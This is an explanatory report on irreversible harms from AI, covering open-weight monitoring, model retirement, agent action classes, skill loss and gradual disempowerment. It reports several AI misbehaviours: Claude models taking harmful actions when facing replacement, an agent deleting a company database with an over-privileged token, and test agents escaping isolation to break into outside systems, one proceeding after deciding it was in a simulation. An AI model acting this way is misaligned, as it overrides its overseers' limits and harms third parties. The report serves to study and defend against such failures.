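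Open weights also help people discover a model's risks, because outside researchers can examine and alter the model without its developer's permission. NTIA's *Recommendations* warns that banning open weights would limit the evidence regulators need to decide whether a ban is justified. However, what people learn from a published model can only inform decisions about later ones. This argument for open weights is therefore strong when a model's worst plausible misuse is bearable, but weak when the model could help a small group cause mass deaths.

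### Monitoring open models since 2024

In July 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government choose early indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. If an indicator reached its threshold, officials would consider limits on publishing weights or other measures, such as controls on materials people could use to make weapons.

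Because an ability may be impossible to remove once a model that has it is published, NTIA wanted officials to watch closed models for early warning. It called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway". If the runway is nine months and a new rule takes a year to pass, a government that waits until closed models have a dangerous ability will pass its rule three months after open models have it too. The government needs to have a rule ready or commit in advance to acting on an earlier sign of the ability.

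Only part of this plan has survived. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models. But the government has continued to test them. The joint assessment of K3 made the kind of comparison NTIA had asked for. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On another test, the leading models reached the most serious level of attack in about 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did not reach it in any.

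These results gave officials some idea of how much time they had, but UK AISI and CAISI named no score at which either government would act. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in the institutes' earlier tests. Without a threshold, it is unclear whether that result should have prompted action. The monitoring has produced evidence, but conditional escalation would also require commitments to act on it.

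Washington also could not have stopped a company in Beijing from publishing its weights. NTIA had warned that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls. Baptista reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help people find software flaws. Any trigger for open models would need both governments to respond to it, because people anywhere can download a model that either country allows.

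### Retiring a model without losing it

Developers also withdraw models that have caused no problems, usually to make room for newer ones. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Retirement also has drawbacks. Some users prefer an older model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers lose the chance to study it. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. More speculatively, Anthropic thinks models might have interests that retirement affects.

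In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Deleting the weights would destroy the option of bringing a model back, and it would save little money because storing a file is much cheaper than running a service. Deletion might still be justified for a model so dangerous that the risk of someone stealing the stored weights outweighed the value of keeping them.

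Preserving a retired model's weights doesn't help its users until someone pays to run the model again. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but has kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to software developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models, so their users could wait indefinitely for access even though the weights still exist.

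The promise also depends on the company's survival. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closed, and to keep them private until they were safe to release.

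## AI agents and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act, for example by editing files, sending messages or spending money. Releasing a model is one large decision about reversibility, whereas an agent can face hundreds of small ones in a single task. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible action early in a task limits every later correction.

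An action can be irreversible without being physical. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) gives the examples of a judge publishing a sentence and a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade.

### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

An agent's operators have to sort its actions in advance, because nobody can calculate the option value of every action while the agent works. In the simplest scheme, the agent acts freely when an action can easily be undone. It shows a preview or waits before acting when undoing the action would be difficult or expensive, so that someone can object. It needs a person's approval when the action cannot be undone.

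Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a finer version with five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act |
| Restorable | The agent puts the earlier state back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
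| Irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if the agent or its operators have a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Posting a public message is therefore not restorable, even if the agent can delete it, because people may already have read it. Under the scheme, any unrecognised action counts as irreversible.

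*POLAR* (2026) instead scores how fully a proposed action could be reversed. The system searches for actions that would reverse it and blocks the proposal if the score is too low. In the simplest case, an action with an exact inverse scores 1, one that a refund could repair with a 10 percent loss scores 0.9, and one with effects outside the system scores 0.

Asking a person also has a cost. Let p be the probability that the action is a mistake, q the probability that the person would notice, L the loss that would remain after the best available repair, and c the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

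p × q × L > c

Suppose an interruption costs €2 of someone's time, one action in 500 is a mistake, and the person notices 80 percent of mistakes. The agent should ask when L, the loss that would remain after any undo, is more than €1,250. A good undo makes L small, so the agent can correct a spelling without asking. But L is also small for a temporary file that nobody needs, even if its deletion is permanent, so an agent that considers only reversibility will ask about such files too often.

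### Tidying a company's database

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a database of 50,000 customers. The agent could sort its steps like this:

| Step | How to undo it | Class | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for duplicates and errors | Nothing to undo | No effect | Go ahead |
| Copy the database to separate storage | Delete the copy | Restorable | Go ahead and report |
| Correct misspelt city names | Put the old spellings back | Restorable | Go ahead and report |
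| Buy a €200 address-checking service | Cancel for a partial refund | Compensable | Use the agreed budget |
| Merge 1,200 pairs of duplicate records | Separate them by hand, keeping any later edits | Hard to recover | Show a preview and ask |
| Hide 3,000 inactive accounts for 30 days | Show them again | Restorable | Go ahead and report |
| Email 400 customers to check their details | No undo | Irreversible | Get approval for the text and the list |
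| Erase the hidden accounts and their backups | No undo | Irreversible | Get approval |

The agent can undo its corrections to the city names only because it copied the database first, and it should test that copy before relying on it. Hiding the accounts for a month before deleting them gives staff time to notice if one belongs to an active customer. The company pays for a little extra storage, but it can postpone the irreversible deletion until it knows more.

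### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI used a similar approach for Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser. According to Operator's January 2025 system card, OpenAI trained it to ask before consequential steps such as placing an order or sending an email. In tests, it asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. Later that year, OpenAI added guidance on autonomy to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, directing them to stay within a scope agreed with the user and to limit side effects.

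Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should take special care before destructive actions, since that is when stopping to ask is most likely to be worth the delay. Waiting for people can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so the constitution also says Claude should look for ways to ask without stopping work and to make its choices easy to reverse.

Toolmakers can supply some of the information an agent needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its November 2025 specification lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as one that interacts with outside systems. Under the specification, developers should not trust these labels unless they trust whoever wrote them.

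Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels with their own draft classification of 481 tools and found that 118 would fall into a different class. The MCP labels can't describe compensable actions, so they can't distinguish a refundable purchase from a final one. But the draft classification is uncertain too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 became stricter.

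### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's computer that allowed far more than the task required, and used it to delete the storage volume.

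TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder complained that one command could delete the data and the backups stored with it, with no confirmation required. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway first indicated that it could not recover the database, but restored it within days, apparently in full.

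Railway keeps backups at another site in case of disasters, whether or not customers set up their own. After the deletion, the backups looked unavailable to PocketOS, which could not undo the deletion itself, but Railway could.

The agent sent its command through an older route that deleted the volume immediately. If it had used Railway's dashboard, the company would have had 48 hours to cancel. Railway has since added the same delay to the older route. *Revisable by Design* (2026) recommends this kind of repair, arguing that better tools can make an action easier to undo once an agent has taken it, but a better model or prompt can't. Even so, a delay helps only if someone notices in time. A deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday would become final on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen.

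Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The raw footage survived, but the backup system had failed and nobody had a working copy of the edit, so the deletion was irreversible and the editors had to cut the whole season again. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

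### Teaching systems to recognise irreversible actions

Researchers were working on this problem before language models could use tools. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a program to guess which of two moments from the same sequence of events came first. If a glass is whole in one moment and broken in the other, the order is obvious, which suggests that the change is irreversible. If a cart is slightly further left in one moment, the order is hard to guess, because the cart could have moved either way.

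They used these guesses to steer a second program away from irreversible actions. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where players can push boxes but not pull them, this discouraged the program from pushing boxes into positions where they would be stuck. The method doesn't need a list of dangers. But it learns from recorded behaviour, so a change that people could undo but never did would look irreversible.

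*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents stop when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task and refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single detail. Agents that always act or always refuse score zero, and guessing gets at most 25 percent of pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent, and 13 models scored below 50 percent.

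Some agents detected the problem only after they had acted. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book another would cancel first, then find no suitable seat and report the failure, leaving the passenger with no flight. Liu and colleagues also found that how well an agent completed tasks had little to do with whether it stopped when it should.

The newest models do better on at least one kind of mistake. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named customer. Sometimes two reservations matched the name, so the agent should have asked which one the customer meant. The researchers varied how much the search revealed and counted how often agents went ahead:

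| Matching reservations | What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Newest Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| Two | One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | One reservation only | 79% | 93–100% |

In the third case, the newest models always looked up the second reservation and then held back. In the last case, they had no sign that the second reservation existed, so the remedy is a better search tool rather than better judgement. Zhao and colleagues also tested a customer-service task in which two customers had the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Checking the customer's street as well prevented most of these errors without making the agents much less likely to finish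 the task.

An undo can also make agents less careful. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to restore cancelled records, the agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 mentioned the doubt to the user in no more than half of the cases, and an undo is little use to a customer who doesn't know that anything has gone wrong.

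### When an undo destroys later work

The same action can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a colleague adding a paragraph before anyone noticed the agent's mistake. Restoring the saved copy removed the mistake but erased the colleague's paragraph every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the method left the decision to a person.

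Even closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the browser and the page. In tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A list that classifies tools by name can't capture these differences, so operators have to test whether an action can be undone under the conditions in which the agent will work.

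### Small steps and routine approvals

A long task can include several irreversible actions even if nearly every action is reversible. If 97 percent of an agent's actions can be fully undone, a 200-action task will still include, on average, six that can't. Similarly, an agent that may spend up to €50 per purchase without asking can spend €2,000 in 40 purchases unless the operator also limits the total.

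Two steps that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. Reading a customer's file changes nothing, and visiting a website usually changes nothing either. But an agent that has read the file could reveal its contents to the website, and that cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read data, the system asks for approval before any action that could send that data to an unapproved destination.

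The researchers applied this rule to recordings of earlier tests in which attackers had tried to trick agents. It would have required approval in each of 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule, which required approval for changes but not for reading, would have done so in 18. The difference came entirely from treating website visits as possible leaks.

Approval works only if people read the requests. In 1,209 ordinary tasks, the system would have made 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per task. Only 119 of the 770 tasks the agent had originally completed successfully would have run without interruption. Someone who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would see about 30 requests, nearly all of them harmless, and could easily start approving them without reading them.

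Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it run with automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them may have been watching it work instead of approving each step. That can be a sensible way to supervise reversible actions, but interrupting the agent cannot undo an email it has already sent.

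If habit reduces the chance of noticing a mistake from 80 to 10 percent, asking is worthwhile only when more than €10,000 is at stake, up from €1,250 in the earlier calculation. More requests could reduce that chance further by giving people more practice at ignoring them. It is better to make more actions reversible and save the requests for the few that aren't.

### Agents that left their test environments

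Developers rely on isolated test environments to make dangerous actions reversible. If an agent damages a simulated company, staff can delete the simulation and start again. But in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They did this to try to find answers to their test problems, without any person telling them to. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what the models could do.

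In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI fixed some of the faults in early July, resumed testing, and discovered the wider problem on July 19. A rule to stop all such tests at the first unauthorised connection could have ended them nearly eight weeks earlier.

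OpenAI could rebuild its own systems and replace stolen passwords. But the agents had also obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. Deleting the public copy can't remove any copies that other people made.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of outside organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models reached these systems through an internet connection that Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left open, not by breaking out of a sealed environment. The models' instructions had stated that there was no connection. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

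Because of those instructions, the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. The harmful software it published was online for only about an hour, but 15 outside systems ran it. An agent that can identify irreversible actions can still cause irreversible harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

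The oldest of the three models continued even after identifying its target as real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three separate incidents. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and plans closer monitoring. OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning.

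The European Commission has since asked both companies for information under the EU's AI Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered these insufficient. The Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, and that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

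The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the law applies. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A research exemption is easiest to justify when the effects of the research stay inside the laboratory, as the early rules on recombinant DNA required, but these tests affected companies that had never agreed to take part.

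## AI harms that become irreversible gradually

A company can guard against an agent's irreversible actions by requiring approval for each one, but this doesn't prevent harm that becomes irreversible through a series of reversible steps. Suppose a hospital starts using AI to read its scans. In the first week, it could switch the system off and carry on as before. After a year, switching it off would cause some disruption. After fifteen years, most of the radiologists who learned the job without AI have retired, and the hospital has planned its staffing around the system's speed, so switching it off would mean turning patients away.

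### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He adds that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

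Both halves of the dilemma arise from building a technology into social and economic life. People discover its effects this way, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, but this also makes it hard to remove. Gans's model treats adoption as either reversible or permanent from the start, so it leaves out this drawback of learning by use.

Collingridge advised people to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where they can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it. He also recommended keeping several technical options available, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when forecasts are wrong, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. The hospital could follow this advice by adopting AI one department at a time, keeping a second supplier, and having some radiologists read scans unaided, though all of these measures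 cost money.

### How fast the cost of undoing rises

In the earlier example, the town should develop its wood now only if restoring it would cost less than 8. That calculation assumed a fixed cost. If the cost instead starts at 1 and rises 30 percent a year, it passes 8 in the eighth year.

If the research on the wood's plants takes ten years, restoration will cost almost 14 by the time the town gets the results. With the other figures unchanged, the town should have left the wood alone, even though restoration was cheap when it decided. From the twelfth year, restoration costs more than 20, so the town wouldn't restore the wood even if the researchers found the drug.

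| Yearly growth in the cost of undoing | Cost passes 8 | Cost passes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 22 | Year 32 |
| 20% | Year 12 | Year 17 |
| 30% | Year 8 | Year 12 |
| 50% | Year 6 | Year 8 |

A ten-year study is fast enough only if the cost of undoing the harm grows by less than about 23 percent a year. Planners therefore need to know the current cost, how quickly it is rising, and when the evidence will arrive. If they ask only "could we still undo this?" at each annual review, the answer will be yes for years, because each year adds only a little to the cost.

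The 30 percent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. But there are several reasons to expect the cost to rise.

### Why AI could become harder to give up

People lose skills they don't use, and some never learn them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that this can begin before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to read scans in ten years, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will have less reason to teach them. The resulting shortage makes AI more necessary.

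Institutions also reorganise themselves around a technology, which makes it hard to replace. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from routines, money already spent and the need to coordinate. Britain settled a dispute between rival railway gauges by law in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Once every train and platform fits one gauge, switching to a slightly better one isn't worth the trouble.

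*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) models this process. In the model, work tends to go to the human or AI with the highest score, which is quality per unit of cost plus a bonus for fitting in with the rest of the organisation. The bonus grows with use. Suppose AI starts with a score of 6 and no bonus, human staff score 5, and each year of use adds 1 to AI's bonus. After five years AI scores 11. If its supplier then doubled the price, the 6 would fall to 3, but with the bonus AI would still score 8 against the staff's 5 and keep the work.

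Some people will also come to depend on AI for their income. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their workers and their suppliers, with the money and influence to defend the technology. People who have formed close relationships with AI systems may also resist losing them. But people who have lost work to AI could organise against it, so political pressure won't necessarily make reversal harder.

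Finally, AI can take over decisions for which people remain formally responsible. Suppose AI makes 10,000 decisions a day for a benefits office. Ten officials who each spend six hours a day reviewing them would have about 22 seconds per decision. If a proper decision takes an official 20 minutes, the office would need more than 550 officials to take the work back. Shu and Wei argue that competition pushes organisations towards this because human review is slow and expensive. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no data on how far it has gone.

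### A model of skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned the loss of skills into a pair of equations. H is people's capability at some kind of work, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of that work they delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning. People learn at a rate α, but only from work they still do themselves, and slowly if they have little skill to build on. The small number ε, normally 0.01, lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. The second term represents forgetting, at a rate β, which increases with the share of work they delegate.

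In the other equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, is higher than their own and when others around them delegate. As they lose skill, the AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate still more.

Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people following these rules. AI did little harm to their skills until it became nearly as capable as an expert, at which point their capability collapsed:

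| AI's capability (K) | People's eventual capability (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The paper puts the threshold at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. The "paradox" in its title is that a better AI leaves people less capable.

The data support much less than this. Park and colleagues estimated β from four studies of students using a chatbot, doctors using AI, people using satellite navigation and pilots using autopilots. Each estimate relies on a single measured decline, which an equation with an adjustable rate was bound to fit. They also fitted the first equation to pupils' mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit was close, but they measured delegation by internet access, so the fit is weak evidence about AI. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of decline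 but not the existence of a threshold.

Their method of measuring K also makes the threshold hard to use as a warning. They compare AI's scores on exams and coding tests with experts' scores. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025, so AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. Park and colleagues note that test scores may overstate how well AI does real work. Skills also take time to fade.

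Park and colleagues write in places that even removing the AI completely could not restore a lost capability, but their equation does not support this. If everyone stops delegating, D is zero, and in the equation capability grows again even from nothing, reaching one half after about 4.6/α. With the α they estimated from the school scores, 0.013 if taken as a yearly rate, this would take about 350 years, or 35 if people relearned ten times faster.

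Recovery is also faster when more survives. If a profession had kept its teachers, manuals and apprenticeships, so that ε were 0.1 instead of 0.01, reaching one half would take about half as long. Whether the loss is irreversible therefore depends mostly on how fast people can relearn, which the four studies of decline do not estimate.

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that people must do some of their work without AI. At a K of 0.9, requiring this for a fifth of tasks raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but 0.305 is still less than a third of what people could have had. Requiring it for two-fifths of tasks raised capability to 0.528.

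### What studies of AI users have found

Some of the best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to spot growths in the bowel and clinics record detection rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, the same study that supplied the medical figure in Park and colleagues' model. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without AI.

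This study was a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 procedures, not a randomised trial as *Brainrot* (2026) describes it, so something other than AI may have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial went a step further and took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

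| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients where needed, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last. They suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when their unaided work was measured. But the trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. Given its margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23 percent.

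*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Kudo, Ide and colleagues) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors' detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years.

None of these studies covers complete beginners. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The results are fairly reassuring about doctors who already have the skill, but they don't show whether someone who trains with AI from the first day would ever acquire it.

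Experiments with learners are less reassuring. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the better controlled of two trials on fractions, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 problems, and then everyone had to solve three without it. Those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked alone.

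Most of the loss occurred among participants who had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial as a whole. The final problems came right after a session of about 15 minutes, so the trial shows that the effect appears quickly but not whether it lasts.

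*Brainrot* describes a similar result from Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it.

Reliance on AI seems to be growing quickly, at least in some groups. In the three-wave survey behind *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants who treated AI as a normal tool for regular work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 percent. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how hard it would be for participants to stop using AI.

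### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from skills to people's influence over society as a whole. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, economies and governments would depend less on people, and there would be less reason to keep people content.

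The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue. Such states depend less on taxing their citizens, who then tend to have less say in politics. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might develop the same way. It could also use AI for policing and surveillance, so it would have less to fear from protests or from officers who refuse orders.

Fixing a harm in one area can cause harm in another. If the government taxes AI profits and shares out the revenue, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising to protect the arrangement. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as firms and governments keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time.

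Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be "effectively irreversible" and could even end in human extinction. People normally correct a society's mistakes with votes, strikes, spending and protest, and they would have lost these tools. The change would become harder to undo while the people who wanted to undo it became less able to do so.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that people would still own the companies and could have AI invest for them. Wages might disappear, but the income would go to human shareholders. The likely result would be extreme inequality between people, not the disempowerment of everyone, unless AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals people did not want. The notes also argue that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond, possibly with AI's help.

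*Also very rough response*, a reply by the paper's authors, argues that shares and savings have value only while the state protects them. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living, but if there were no paid work, they might have nothing. The reply also questions whether formal power guarantees real power, since the British government collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it spends them. Another commenter answered that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this.

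Jedlička makes a related criticism, that the original paper describes forces that speed up the process but few that would slow it down. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so a single global outcome is unlikely. But resistance doesn't always succeed. The textile workers' direct impact was short-lived, and power looms remained in use.

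The critics argue that people can respond to problems as they emerge, which is the usual rule for reversible harms. This is sound if people recognise the problem while correcting it is still practical. Kulveit and colleagues explain why that might not happen, but neither they nor their critics estimate how quickly correction would become harder.

### When societies have reversed course

Societies have sometimes given up technologies that almost everyone used. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol became the standard fuel in most of the world. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, after workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

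Phasing out leaded petrol remained manageable because refineries had other ways to prevent knocking. Some powerful companies also came to benefit from the change, since lead ruined the catalytic converters that American carmakers began fitting widely in the mid-1970s. Drivers did not have to relearn a skill. Even with these advantages, the world took nearly a century to act fully on the first warnings. A hospital that gave up AI might have a harder task, because it would need trained people to replace it.

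Institutions can also recover a skill they have stopped teaching. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation, the use of the stars to find a ship's position, after satellite navigation became standard. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the Naval Academy still had instructors to learn from. In Park and colleagues' terms, ε was still large. If countries and professions adopt AI at different speeds, the slower ones might preserve skills for the others.

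Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that society has more than one chance to regulate AI because governments can also change their rules. But changing a rule won't bring back a workforce that has retired.

### Measuring the cost of undoing

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Such figures would show growing reliance, but heavy use can be cheap to reverse. An office that uses AI to draft every email could go back to writing its own tomorrow. To find out whether the cost of undoing is rising, someone has to test what happens without AI:

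| What may become hard to undo | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Regular users' work without AI, and the number of trainees | Scores fall, or fewer people train |
| Rebuilt institutions | Time and money needed to run a service without AI for a day | Each drill takes more of both |
| Dependent interests | Jobs, profits and political spending that rely on AI | Opposition to any limit grows |
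| Delegated decisions | How many deliberately planted errors human reviewers catch | Reviewers catch fewer |

Park and colleagues add that systems close to a sudden change often recover more slowly from disturbances and vary more from one measurement to the next. If staff took longer to return to their usual standard after each AI outage, that could be an early sign of trouble, even if their average performance still looked normal.

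Regulators could use these measurements before anyone knows whether the technology is harmful. Suppose yearly drills put the cost of undoing at 1, then 1.3, then 1.7. After two years, a regulator can see that at this rate the cost will pass 8 before a ten-year study of the harm is finished. The regulator could pay for a faster study, slow down adoption or require regular practice without AI. If practice reduced the growth to 15 percent a year from then on, the cost would be about 5 when the ten-year study ended.

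## Conditional limits on the development of frontier AI

Reliance on AI builds up over years, so a regulator has time to measure it and respond. Some researchers fear that the harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could be faster and more complete. A company might build a system that nobody can control and that kills everyone or takes power permanently. This is the hardest case for the rule about reversible and irreversible harms because the harm would be final, delay could also lead to many deaths, and experts disagree widely about the probability.

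### Existential risk

In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanent and drastic damage to its potential for a good future. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires that everyone die. If AI systems took over governments and economies and people could never regain control, humanity might survive but lose most of its potential. A war that killed half of all people would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

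Irreversibility is therefore part of the definition, and Ord concludes that humanity can't manage such risks by trial and error.

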